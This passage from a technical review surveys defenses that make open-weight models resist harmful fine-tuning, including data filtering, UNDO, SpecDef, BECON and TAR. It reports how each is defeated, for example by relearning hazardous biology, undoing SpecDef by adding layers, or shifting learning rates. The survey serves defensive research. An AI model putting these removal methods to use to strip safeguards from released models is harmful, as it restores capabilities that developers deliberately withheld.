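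This approach has no guarantee like the one for filtering. Output probabilities can contain more information than a model's chosen answers. If unlearning makes a true answer conspicuously unlikely, a student can learn that pattern. The distillation text may also contain hazardous documents, since the method is meant to work on unlabelled pretraining data. The student learns little from these documents because it trains to copy the teacher's predictions about them instead of their words, but it could still learn something.

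Distilling into a fresh network is nearly as expensive as training one. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned weights and then repairs them by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

Here N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a network, β sets its scale, and α sets how far the weights move from the unlearned model toward noise. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the developer retrains from scratch. Larger values of α made the model more resistant to relearning, but the damage took longer to repair. In the language and arithmetic experiments, the strongest settings matched the relearning resistance of perfect filtering with 60 to 80% of the compute needed for full retraining. They also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

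Results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with α = 0.25 to Gemma-2-2B, an existing open-weight model, and tested it on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. It slowed relearning in every case but lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The repair used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus, which the researchers suspect is too little. A developer with the full corpus could probably do better, but nobody has shown this for a large model.

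### Slower than never-trained

Developers can make harmful material harder to relearn than filtering alone does. In the *DETER* experiments, developers filtered an educational web corpus by removing the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of the corpus's tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on a subset of the removed documents, which pushed the model away from predicting them. The attacker tried to match an unfiltered model's loss on PubMed, a collection of medical papers.

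| Experiment | Method | Tokens to relearn | Relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million parameters | RMU | 13 million | 0.15 |
| | Filtering, biology only | 85 million | 1 |
| | SGTM | 92 million | 1.1 |
| *DETER*: medicine, 1 billion parameters | Filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| | Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| | Token-level filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
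| | Filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20 |

Suppression's advantage grew from threefold at 113 million parameters to 20-fold at 1 billion. Since both models lack the filtered material, suppression seems to combine removal with obstruction. The absolute number of tokens required is still tiny, at 2.09 million, or about 0.01% of what the model trained on.

The two filtering baselines differ by a factor of 850, probably because the experiments define recovery differently. Shilov and colleagues trained and tested on Wikipedia, where the unfiltered model had also learned its biology. The unfiltered medical model had learned from web pages, so an attacker who trains it on PubMed can lower the loss just by teaching it the style and vocabulary of medical papers. The amount of training needed to relearn material is therefore meaningful only relative to a model from the same experiment that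 was never trained on that material.

### Filter errors and mixed-use knowledge

Shilov and colleagues cite a precision of 44% and a recall of 98% for the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance*. The classifier caught nearly all the target documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. A stricter threshold for flagging documents would keep more harmless science but miss more hazardous material. Errors do more harm with suppression, because a harmless document that ends up among the suppression examples trains the model against useful knowledge.

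Hazardous passages also occur inside useful documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. They found that this works better as models grow, and that it withstands adversarial fine-tuning about ten times better than a leading unlearning method. In the *DETER* experiments, the largest model needed roughly twice as much effort to relearn the material after token-level filtering as after document filtering, with a similar or slightly greater loss of general performance.

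Filtering is less useful against tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, while a model can learn toxicity from almost anywhere.

### Capabilities rebuilt from related science

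Even a perfect filter would not remove what a model can infer from permitted material. Maiwald and colleagues tested this by taking the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins or their close relatives and fine-tuning it only on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins. The correlation between its predictions and the measured effects of viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before any fine-tuning. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and stayed 0.091 ahead, so the non-viral measurements only partly made up for the missing data.

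The effect of filtering also varied widely between viruses. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018 across nine sets of measurements. A developer who checked only the average could conclude that filtering had worked for a virus where it had little effect.

Teaching false facts does not seem to close the gap. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the hazardous corpus with errors and added the result to the final training phase. This often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. They suspect the rewritten texts familiarized the models with biological concepts, which helped them guess the right options.

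### The cost of starting over

For a developer about to train a model, filtering adds little compute and SGTM adds around 5%. For a developer with a finished model, either method requires another full pretraining run, and UNDO at its strongest still takes more than half as much compute as that run. By contrast, Rosati and colleagues report that their curvature edit, SpecDef, takes under 15 seconds on a model with 20 billion parameters.

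The difference matters most when developers discover a hazard late. A filter covers only what they considered dangerous before training began, so a new concern requires new labels and another training run. Removable modules help only with subjects that developers separated in advance. Unlearning followed by distillation lets developers choose the target after training, but it requires the original corpus or a good substitute, and enough compute to repair the model.

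## Slowing training by distorting the loss curvature

A developer can leave harmful knowledge in a model but change the curvature of the loss around the released weights, so that gradient descent moves toward the harmful capability slowly or breaks the model on the way. These methods have more mathematical support than most forms of optimization obstruction, because textbook results connect curvature to the speed of training.

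### How curvature limits the learning rate

Take a model with a single weight θ and the loss ½hθ², which has its minimum at 0. The number h is the curvature. The gradient is hθ, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηhθₜ = (1 − ηh) θₜ

At η = 1/h, the weight reaches the minimum in one step. Between 1/h and 2/h, it overshoots but lands closer each time. Above 2/h, which is 0.02 when h = 100, each overshoot is larger than the last and training diverges.

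The loss of a real model, with its billions of weights, curves more sharply in some directions than in others. The singular values of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measure this curvature along its main directions, from the sharpest (σ_max) to the flattest (σ_min). Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate η for every direction, so the sharpest direction limits how large η can be. At η = 1/σ_max, each step multiplies the error along the flattest direction by 1 − σ_min/σ_max, so that error shrinks slowly when the condition number κ = σ_max/σ_min is large.

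If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction, then at this learning rate

‖θₜ − θ\*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖²

where θ\* is the minimum. The squared distance to the minimum therefore shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − 1/κ per step. Shrinking the right-hand side a thousandfold takes t = ln 1000 / (−ln(1 − 1/κ)) steps, or roughly 6.9κ when κ is large. That is about 66 steps at a condition number of 10 and about 69,000 at 10,000.

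Fine-tuning losses are not convex in general. For non-convex losses, Rosati and colleagues use a convergence-rate bound that grows with the square of both the largest curvature and the distance to a stopping point. They chose to raise the curvature after considering two alternatives. A defender could try to trap the attacker in a bad local minimum, but such minima are rare and hard to find, and random noise in training can escape them. A defender could also start the model further from the harmful weights, but the distance is usually short, and attempts to increase it by gradient ascent have not worked well.

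### Condition-number immunization

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, turned the convergence bound into a definition of an immunized model. Their attacker uses linear probing, which keeps the released model frozen as a feature extractor and trains only a new linear layer on top. In the theory, the extractor is also linear, a square matrix θ that multiplies the input. With squared error as the loss, the Hessian of the attacker's problem is

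H = θᵀKθ, with K = XᵀX

where the rows of X are the inputs in the harmful dataset. The labels do not appear, so the defender needs only examples of harmful inputs. The model counts as immunized under three conditions:

- The condition number of H for the harmful data is much larger than it would be without the extractor.
- The condition number for the benign data is no larger than it would be without the extractor.
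- The model still performs well on the benign task.

One matrix θ has to serve both datasets, so success depends on how their K matrices differ. If the two matrices are proportional, every θ gives them the same condition number and immunization is impossible. Immunization can still work when the main directions of the two datasets coincide in the same order, although Zheng and colleagues rule this out. For example, suppose K has diagonal entries 100 and 1 for the benign data, and 2 and 1 for the harmful data. Shrinking the first feature tenfold lowers the benign condition number from 100 to 1 and raises the harmful one from 2 to 50.

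Their algorithm adds two penalties to ordinary training. If H has k non-zero singular values σ₁ to σ_k, the penalty that makes the harmful problem harder is

R_ill = 1 / (½ · mean(σᵢ²) − ½ · σ_min²)

Lowering the first penalty pushes the smallest singular value further below the average. The other penalty pulls the largest singular value of the benign problem down toward the average. Each penalty, applied alone in small enough steps, provably moves its condition number in the intended direction if the extreme singular value is unique. This guarantee does not cover training with both penalties and the task loss together.

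The first experiments used linear models. On house-price data, the "harmful" task was to predict a home's sale price and the benign task was to predict its lot size. The team then tested two image networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT), changing only their last blocks. For these networks, the harmful task was to recognize car models or identify the country where a photo was taken.

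| Model and harmful task | Harmful condition number | Benign condition number | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, house prices | × 18.9 | × 0.05 | n/a |
| Linear, handwritten digits | × 6.3 | × 0.15 | n/a |
| ResNet18, cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
| ResNet18, countries | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| ViT, cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT, countries | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

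The paper's main score divides the first change by the second, which gives 356 for house prices. On a logarithmic scale, about half of that comes from making the benign task easier, which does nothing to stop an attacker. The number of steps in the bound is roughly proportional to the condition number, so an increase of 2.4 times suggests an attack about 2.4 times as long. Even the best result in the table suggests an attack only 21 times as long.

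The linear case also shows that this kind of protection depends heavily on the attacker's choice of algorithm. The extractor can be invertible, in which case the features keep all the information in the input. An attacker can then solve a linear regression with a few dozen features exactly, without gradient descent, and the condition number hardly matters unless it is large enough to cause rounding errors. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only linear extractors and linear probing. Their experiments on deep networks are also limited to linear probing, so they do not show what happens when an attacker retrains the whole network.

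### A slow bound does not prove slow training

The convergence bound is an upper limit on the remaining distance, so an attacker can use it to find how many steps will be enough. A defender needs a lower limit, to show that a given number of steps will not be enough. Nguyen and colleagues make this objection to condition-number immunization. For example, if the error at release lies entirely along the sharpest direction of a quadratic loss, a single step at η = 1/σ_max removes it, whether the condition number is 10 or 10,000. Rosati and colleagues also derive their step counts from upper bounds, so the same objection applies there.

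Nguyen and colleagues therefore derived a lower bound. Let Gₜ be the gap between the loss after t steps and its minimum. For κ > 2 and a learning rate between 1/(κσ_max) and 2/σ_max,

Gₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(3(t+1)) G₀ − c Σᵢ (1 − 1/κ)^(3(t−i)) ‖∇L(θᵢ)‖²

where c = (η − 1/(κσ_max))(1 − 1/κ²) and the sum runs over the steps from i = 0 to t. (The sum in the paper starts at i = 1. Repeating the one-step inequality in the proof gives a term for the released weights as well, and without that term the one-step example above would violate the bound.)

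A large condition number makes the first term fall slowly. The second term subtracts an amount that depends on the gradients during training, and if these are large, the right-hand side becomes negative and guarantees nothing. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a defender also needs the gradients of the harmful loss to be small, so that the released model sits on a plateau of that loss.

The gradient can be small when the model has learned the harmful task, but also when the loss is still well above its minimum. Under the same assumptions, this gap in loss can be as large as ‖∇L‖²/(2σ_min), so a gradient of length 0.01 is compatible with a gap of 1 if σ_min is 0.00005 or less. Lowering σ_min, which raises the condition number, therefore also allows a plateau far from the harmful minimum.

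The result assumes a strongly convex loss and gradients computed on the full dataset, and neither assumption holds when someone fine-tunes a language model. It also requires small gradients at every step of the attack, but the defender can shape the loss only near the released weights, so an attacker who trains past that region may encounter large gradients.

### BECON

BECON, the method that Nguyen and colleagues built on this analysis, trains a model to refuse harmful requests while adding three terms to the loss:

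- The plateau term takes a short trial step of length ρ in the direction that reduces the harmful loss fastest, and penalizes the reduction. For a small step, the reduction is about ρ‖∇L‖, so the penalty pushes the harmful gradient down. Examples whose loss changes most get more weight.
- Another term lowers an estimate of σ_min.
- The last one raises an estimate of σ_max.

Nobody can compute the exact Hessian of a large language model, so the estimates are crude. BECON splits each batch of 16 harmful examples into four groups and computes the gradient for each. It uses the smallest squared gradient length as a stand-in for σ_min and the largest for σ_max. Four gradients can describe the curvature in at most four directions out of millions. The σ_max term also works against the plateau term, since it lengthens the gradient for one group while the plateau term shortens it for all of them.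 On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the researchers measured the curvature for one small set of trained weights and found that the condition number rose.

Their first experiments imitated a company that offers fine-tuning as a service. A customer submits 1,000 examples, of which 200 are harmful, and the harmfulness score is the percentage of answers to malicious prompts that a classifier flags afterward. These are the scores for Llama-2-7B:

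| Customer's task | Refusal training only | With σ terms only | With plateau term only | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 36.3 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 |
| News topics | 34.6 | 13.6 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Maths problems | 23.9 | 20.1 | 8.9 or 10.4 | 3.7 |

The paper gives two figures for the plateau term on maths problems, each from a different comparison. Only the maths results fit the theory well, because each part helped and combining them helped much more. On the other two tasks, the σ terms alone matched or nearly matched the full method. Those terms act on gradient lengths and may suppress harmful gradients directly, so their success is not clear evidence for the curvature explanation either. When Nguyen and colleagues adapted Zheng and colleagues' framework to the same model, it scored between 27.8 and 38.6, slightly worse than refusal training alone.

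An attacker with the weights can train for longer and use only harmful data. The next table compares BECON with RepNoise and with Booster, an earlier defense that also penalizes the drop in harmful loss after a trial step but does not change the condition number.

| Passes through the harmful data | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
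| Booster | 1.4 | 2.6 | 24.3 | 48.8 | 51.9 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

BECON resists harmful fine-tuning for about ten passes and has largely failed by 50, and higher learning rates defeat it sooner. Nguyen and colleagues write that it "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it." Booster did slightly better in every attack of ten or more passes, so the curvature terms seem to add little against a persistent attacker. These results come from single runs. When the team repeated the 20-pass attack with three random seeds, BECON averaged 25.6 with little variation, while RepNoise averaged 32.3 and ranged from 16 to 44.

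The team also added BECON's terms to the unlearning method NPO. They removed hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B and then retrained the model on some of the removed text. After three passes, accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from 26% to 51% with NPO alone but stayed at 26% with BECON. With 60 relearning samples, accuracy was 63% with NPO alone and 36% with BECON. These results show resistance to a very small attack, which used a single low learning rate and, with 60 samples, only 15 steps per pass.

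The protected Llama model lost about half a point on MMLU and four to five points on two tests of science questions and everyday reasoning. It could still learn harmless tasks, reaching higher accuracy than the original model on news topics and lower accuracy on maths problems.

### SpecDef

SpecDef, the rescaling method from Rosati and colleagues, is more drastic. It affects training but not the model's output, as a two-weight example shows. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight of 1. A defender can replace this weight with two weights, b = 10,000 and c = 1/10,000, whose product is still 1. With squared error and an input of 1, however, the curvature with respect to c is b², or 100 million, so gradient descent diverges at any learning rate above about 0.00000002.

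In a full network, the singular values of a weight matrix describe how much it stretches signals along particular directions. SpecDef works as follows:

1. Choose some weight matrices. The main language experiments used five at random.
2. Split each one into its singular values and directions.
3. Multiply the largest singular values, 25 per matrix in these experiments, by a factor α.
4. Insert a new linear layer that shrinks the same directions by α.

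The new layer is necessary because the activation functions in most language models do not pass a scale factor through unchanged, so the next existing layer cannot cancel the factor. Protecting every layer roughly doubles the size of the model.

Rosati and colleagues prove that this raises the curvature. Parts of the Hessian have the form A·W·C, where W is one of the weight matrices and A and C depend on the rest of the network and the data. For each such part,

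σ_max(Hessian) ≥ σ(A) · σ_max(W) · σ(C) · cos φ₁ · cos φ₂

where σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of A and C, and the angles φ₁ and φ₂ measure how well the main directions of the three matrices line up. If they line up reasonably well, the largest curvature grows at least in proportion to α. If either angle is 90 degrees, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. The choice of matrix therefore matters. In tests that changed one matrix at a time with α = 10,000, changing the output matrix of an attention block kept harmfulness at 0.06 or below at all three depths tested. Changing one of the MLP matrices in the middle or late layers left it around 0.55.

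SpecDef left benchmark scores nearly unchanged. It also changed perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by at most 0.02, even with α set to one billion.

### Divergence instead of delay

A larger condition number is supposed to make an attack take longer, and an attacker can respond by training for more steps. If training diverges, however, each update makes the model worse, so more steps at the same settings are useless and the attacker has to change something else. The step counts for SpecDef therefore mean something different from others in the literature, because a count of ten usually means that the model broke after ten steps rather than that the attack succeeded.

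Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B models in two ways, by retraining hazardous biology into an unlearned version and by fine-tuning the ordinary chat model on harmful answers. They checked progress every ten steps and stopped when the score passed 60% or when perplexity had doubled, which they counted as divergence. These are averages over three runs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶:

| Factor α | Biology: steps and final score | Runs diverged | Harmful answers: steps and final score | Runs diverged |
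|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unprotected) | 120, 62% | none | 293, 62% | none |
| 1,000 | 176, 42% | some | 33, 67% | some |
| 10,000 | 13, 20% | all | 13, 62% | some |
| 1,000,000 | 10, 22% | all | 10, 4% | all |

At a factor of one million, every run diverged at all five learning rates tested, up to 3 × 10⁻⁵. In the harmful-answer tests at 10,000, a run that stopped after about 13 steps without diverging must have passed the 60% threshold, so at least one of the three attacks succeeded, and far faster than on the unprotected model. The classifier sometimes labels broken text as harmful, which could explain part of this result. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that a modest factor can speed up training by enlarging the gradients without causing divergence. They found that a small factor even helps attackers defeat some earlier defenses.

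The same threshold appeared in a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, which the team attacked with LoRA. Without protection, the attack took between 193 and 580 steps. At α = 1,000, some runs still reached high harmfulness scores, but at α = 10,000, every run diverged by the first check.

Rosati and colleagues suggest choosing α from the lowest learning rate at which a model still learns. Many language models learn nothing below about 10⁻⁶, which suggests an α of at least one million. Adam, the type of optimizer they used in most experiments, helps explain this rule because it rescales its updates so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. In the two-weight example, a step of 10⁻⁵ changes c by a tenth of its value, and so the output by about 10%. With α = 1,000,000, the same step would change the output by about ten times its value.

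If this explanation is right, the product of α and the learning rate should determine whether the defense works, and the team's image experiments support this. They applied SpecDef to a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that no longer produced images in the style of Van Gogh, then tried to restore the style by retraining. With every cross-attention layer protected, the defense held in all settings where the product was 0.1 or more and failed in all settings where it was 0.01 or less. At α = 10,000, for example, it worked at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ but gave no protection at 10⁻⁶. At the highest values of the product, the attacked model produced only black images.

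An attacker can therefore try to offset the factor with a lower learning rate, but at some point rounding prevents this. In 32-bit precision, adding 10⁻¹¹ to a typical weight of 0.02 leaves it unchanged, so most of the network would stop learning. The main language experiments did not test rates below 10⁻⁶, which leaves open whether a slower attack would succeed at α = 10,000. In a toy problem of separating two interlocking spirals, the team searched rates down to 10⁻⁹, and Adam's best accuracy still fell from 81% to 65%.

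Training can diverge even with more sophisticated optimizers that estimate the curvature and adjust their steps to it. Rosati and colleagues tried three. Sophia diverged at a factor of only 1,000 and AdaHessian at 10,000. Muon sometimes trained faster on a model with a factor of 1,000 than on the unprotected one, but diverged in every run at 100,000. Their explanation is that SpecDef also increases how quickly the curvature changes from place to place, so an estimate made at one point is soon wrong.

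SpecDef prevents harmless training as well as harmful training, because the enlarged curvature affects any loss. Rosati and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it means SpecDef fails the trainability condition for immunized models. Condition-number immunization tries to confine the damage to harmful data. Rosati and colleagues suggest combining the two ideas by tying the enlarged singular values to particular kinds of data, but nobody has yet shown that this works. For now, SpecDef suits a developer who wants nobody to fine-tune the released model, and it gives every user with an ordinary reason to customize the model a motive to remove the defense.

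### A limit on convergence-rate control

SpecDef is vulnerable to attackers who understand it. Rosati and colleagues concede that such an attacker could recombine the altered layers. They did not try to hide these layers, because they had found a more general limit, which rests on two theorems.

The first theorem concerns what a defender can change. It considers any modification that leaves the model's outputs practically the same and can raise the largest curvature of the loss to any chosen level. It makes these assumptions:

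- The model is a feed-forward network in which linear layers alternate with activation functions that act on each number separately.
- The activation functions, along with their first and second derivatives, barely amplify their inputs.
- The training inputs have bounded size.

Under these assumptions, only changes to the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit, because the data and the activation functions contribute at most a fixed amount. Rosati and colleagues argue that attention and normalization, which language models also use, are well-behaved enough for the conclusion to hold for those models too.

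The second theorem bounds the number of layers needed to reverse such a change. Suppose the network has n weight layers and M is the largest singular value in any of them. For any whole number k, an equivalent network exists with at most (k − 1)n additional linear layers and no singular value above M^(1/k). If M is one million and k is 3, the largest singular value drops to 100, and a network with 32 weight layers needs at most 64 more. An attacker who knows what the defender did can therefore restore fast training by adding a number of layers that grows linearly with k. To force the attacker to double k, the defender has to square M, from one million to one trillion in this example.

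The theorem limits the singular values of individual layers, which doesn't directly determine the number of steps an attack will take. Even moderate stretching can add up over many layers and destabilize training, so that number has to be measured in experiments.

### The measured cost of undoing SpecDef

The fullest test used SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a chat model with 360 million parameters. Ten steps of fine-tuning undid the unprotected model's refusals. Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to all its layers, which enlarged it to 876 million parameters. They measured how much larger the model had to become before harmful fine-tuning worked again.

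| Factor α | Size needed, relative to the protected model |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
| 1,000,000 | about 6 times |
| 10,000,000 | about 10 times |

The attack raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Rosati and colleagues give these figures alongside the tenfold case. However, they list a total of 4.99 billion parameters, which is 5.7 times the size of the protected model and so fits the sixfold case better. Either way, a hundred steps at 7.5 seconds each would take less than 13 minutes, and many gaming computers have enough memory.

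A tenfold increase would be a more serious obstacle for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, since the attacker would need far more hardware than the developer's ordinary users. Nobody has measured the increase at that scale. In the team's only test on a larger model, which protected a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, adding three layers was enough to undo a factor of one billion. These figures are for one general attack. Recombining the altered layers could take far fewer resources against SpecDef itself, so the figures are better read as an upper estimate of what an informed attacker would need.

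### Which defenses the limit covers

In the main text, Rosati and colleagues apply the limit to "any open-weight safety method maximizing convergence time for unsafe objectives." They also say their work provably rules out convergence-rate control as a route to security. Read literally, these claims would cover almost every form of optimization obstruction.

They are more cautious in their appendix, where they report that earlier defenses leave the singular values of the model's weight matrices nearly unchanged. These defenses therefore do not work by inflating curvature in the way the theorems describe, and they write that their framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class."

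The appendix fits the proofs better. The theorems cover modifications that preserve the model's outputs and raise its largest curvature without limit. BECON instead retrains the model, which changes its outputs, and flattens the harmful loss, which doesn't require high curvature. It also tries to lower the smallest curvature, which the theorems do not address. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless cite the limit when they note that BECON, RepNoise and TAR all end up with similar harmfulness scores under the strongest attacks. The similarity may only mean that all three defenses had failed. Scores of 52 to 56 could be what these attacks produce on any model, and the comparison has no unprotected model to check against. Ordinary fine-tuning also overcame BECON within 50 passes, so a defense that falls outside the theorems can still fail.

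## Training against simulated attackers, and making models collapse

A developer can simulate the attack during training instead of reasoning about curvature. This is a two-level optimization. The inner loop imitates the attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful data for K steps, which turns the current weights θ into new weights attack(θ). The outer loop then evaluates attack(θ) and updates θ once in a way that should make attack(θ) less useful to an attacker while keeping the original model good at ordinary tasks. The developer repeats both loops many times and releases the final θ.

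Gradient ascent only raises the harmful loss at the released weights, and a model can have a high harmful loss there and still be a few steps from a low one. The inner loop lets the developer measure the loss at the point the attacker would reach. The difficulty is working out how to change θ. For a single inner step with learning rate α, the chain rule gives

∇_θ M(attack(θ)) = (I − αH) ∇M(attack(θ))

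where M is the outer loss and H is the Hessian of the harmful loss at θ. Each further inner step adds another factor of this kind. That is manageable for a small network but very expensive for one with billions of weights.

### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed that an attacker should gain nothing by starting from the released model instead of from random weights. They define the attacker's advantage with n harmful examples as

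Eₙ(θ) = max_f S(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max_f S(f(θ_random, Dₙ))

Here Dₙ is the set of examples, f is any fine-tuning procedure the attacker might try, and S is the resulting score on the harmful task. The defense succeeds if Eₙ is zero or less. Henderson and colleagues also defined a version for compute but tested only the data version.

The MLAC (meta-learned adversarial censoring) algorithm lets the simulated attacker learn its own output layer and learning rate, while the outer loop raises the attacker's average loss over the inner steps. With only two possible labels, the model can raise this loss by becoming confidently wrong, which an attacker can undo by flipping its answers. MLAC therefore corrects the simulated attacker's predictions for such flips before computing the loss.

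The experiment used BERT-Tiny and a set of professional biographies. The model had to remain able to identify a person's profession but resist learning to identify their gender. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a random network could learn to identify gender from ten examples. The attacker searched over 50 combinations of settings and trained for up to 1,000 steps. After training with 16 inner steps, the protected model learned to identify gender hardly better than a random network did. Without these steps, which simulate the attack, the method gave no visible protection. Henderson and colleagues concede that an attacker could get around the protection by resetting parts of the network, but would lose some of the benefit of pretraining.

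### What TAR optimizes

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, brought this approach to a chat model with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. To protect against the recovery of hazardous knowledge, TAR starts with an unlearning step that pushes the activations on hazardous text toward random vectors. It then solves

min_θ λ_TR · E_attack[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

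The expectation E averages over a set of simulated attacks, each with K = 64 steps. D_TR contains hazardous text, D_retain contains ordinary text, and the two λ values balance resistance against general ability. L_retain combines the usual prediction loss with a penalty for changing the activations on ordinary text.

L_TR is the negative entropy of the attacked model's next-token predictions. Minimizing it pushes the model toward giving every token the same probability, even after harmful training. TAR computes this on one held-out batch at several points along the simulated attack, for example every fourth step, so a single run represents attacks of many lengths. The objective therefore measures how uncertain the model remains during the first 64 steps, and its behavior after that depends on generalization.

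Henderson and colleagues maximized the attacker's own loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss rose sharply over the first few inner steps, then fell again. Maximizing entropy instead eventually kept the loss high throughout the simulated attack. To protect refusals, TAR uses a different L_TR that rewards the attacked model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

TAR avoids the Hessian by treating the attacker's total movement, attack(θ) − θ, as fixed. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the released weights. This makes training feasible, but it ignores how changing the released weights would alter the attacker's path.

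Increasing K, the number of steps in each simulated attack, from 8 to 64 made the protection last longer, but long simulated attacks require a lot of compute. With 750 outer steps and K = 64, TAR needs about 48,000 simulated attacker steps, whereas an attacker needs compute only for the attacks they choose to run.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The first version of the TAR paper, from 2024, reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps and tested up to 28 attack settings. After an attack, TAR's accuracy on WMDP-Bio averaged 31.3%, compared with 57.7% for RMU and 70.5% for the unprotected model. Two attacks that trained only a small set of parameters succeeded.

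Other researchers then found that the result of a 1,000-step attack depended on the order of the attacker's data. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced the discrepancy to a software library that had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks used data orders that had already appeared in TAR's training. After fixing the fault, they repeated one attack with five different orders. The attacker's loss stayed on the same high plateau for 500 steps in all five runs, then varied from run to run.

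In the version published in 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps. They tested up to 26 attacks, by default 500 steps long, and average accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 35.2%. But an attacker can use whichever attack works best, so the average understates what an attacker could achieve. Six of the 26 attacks raised accuracy above 50%, and the most successful raised it to 68%, almost the level of the unprotected model. They note that TAR is less reliable against learning rates not used in its training, which is consistent with Rosati and colleagues' successful attack on it in about 66 steps.

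In *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) also found inconsistent outcomes, with the same attack on TAR succeeding from some initializations and failing from others.

TAR lowered accuracy on MMLU subjects outside biology from 67.3% to 54.7% before any attack. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR, compared with 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training.

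A defender can repair some weaknesses if it discovers them before release. One kind of attack had broken earlier versions of TAR, so the team added a 64-step version of it to the training set. Average accuracy after 500-step attacks of this kind then fell from 58.7% to 29.7%.

### Image models and longer attacks

*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test of such unanticipated attacks. It covers three defenses related to MLAC and TAR, along with condition-number immunization.

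IMMA protects text-to-image models whose developers have already erased a concept, such as an artist's style. The inner loop fine-tunes the model to restore the concept, and the outer loop adjusts the released weights so that this fine-tuning ends with a higher loss. MIMA extends the protection to several concepts at once.

CLAMP aims to hold for thousands of steps, and developers can apply it to image generators, image classifiers and language models. It tries to make the attacker's training contractive. An update rule F is contractive if, for some c below 1,

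‖F(a) − F(b)‖ ≤ c ‖a − b‖

for any two sets of weights a and b in the region concerned. If repeated updates stay in that region, they converge to a single resting point. When that point lies far from any harmful weights, extra steps do not help the attacker. However, F includes the attacker's data and learning rate. In the one-weight example of gradient descent, the same loss gives contraction at a learning rate below 2/h and divergence above it. A guarantee for one attack of any length may therefore fail for a short attack with other settings.

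### Changing one part of the attack

Li and colleagues score the defenses with a similarity gap ratio. Let U be how well a model performs the harmful task after the attack. The score is

SGR = 100 × (U_unprotected − U_immunized) / U_unprotected

If an attack brings the unprotected model to 0.60 and the immunized one to 0.48, the score is 20. Zero means no protection, and a negative score means that the immunized model learned the harmful task better than the unprotected one. For image generators, U is the similarity between the model's pictures and reference pictures in the artist's style, averaged over three measures. Even pictures in the wrong style have some similarity to the references, so a score of 20 can mean that the immunized model visibly fails to copy the style. The drop in score from the expected attack to the changed one is more informative than the score alone.

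The team varied the harmful training data, the training settings or the starting weights, and kept the other two as the defender expected. For the starting weights, they rewrote the released model in a form that gives the same outputs. These are some of the results:

| Defense and target | What changed | Expected attack | Changed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA, Kelly McKernan | Training data | 23.57 | −1.53 |
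| CLAMP, Tyler Edlin | Training data | 40.08 | 17.93 |
| IMMA, Thomas Kinkade | Learning rate | 18.43 | 0.75 |
| CLAMP, Kelly McKernan | Learning rate | 37.18 | 23.76 |
| MIMA, mean of four groups of artists | Learning rate | 20.77 | −5.30 |
| IMMA, Thomas Kinkade | Starting weights | 18.43 | 4.81 |
| CLAMP, Thomas Kinkade | Starting weights | 30.52 | 7.01 |

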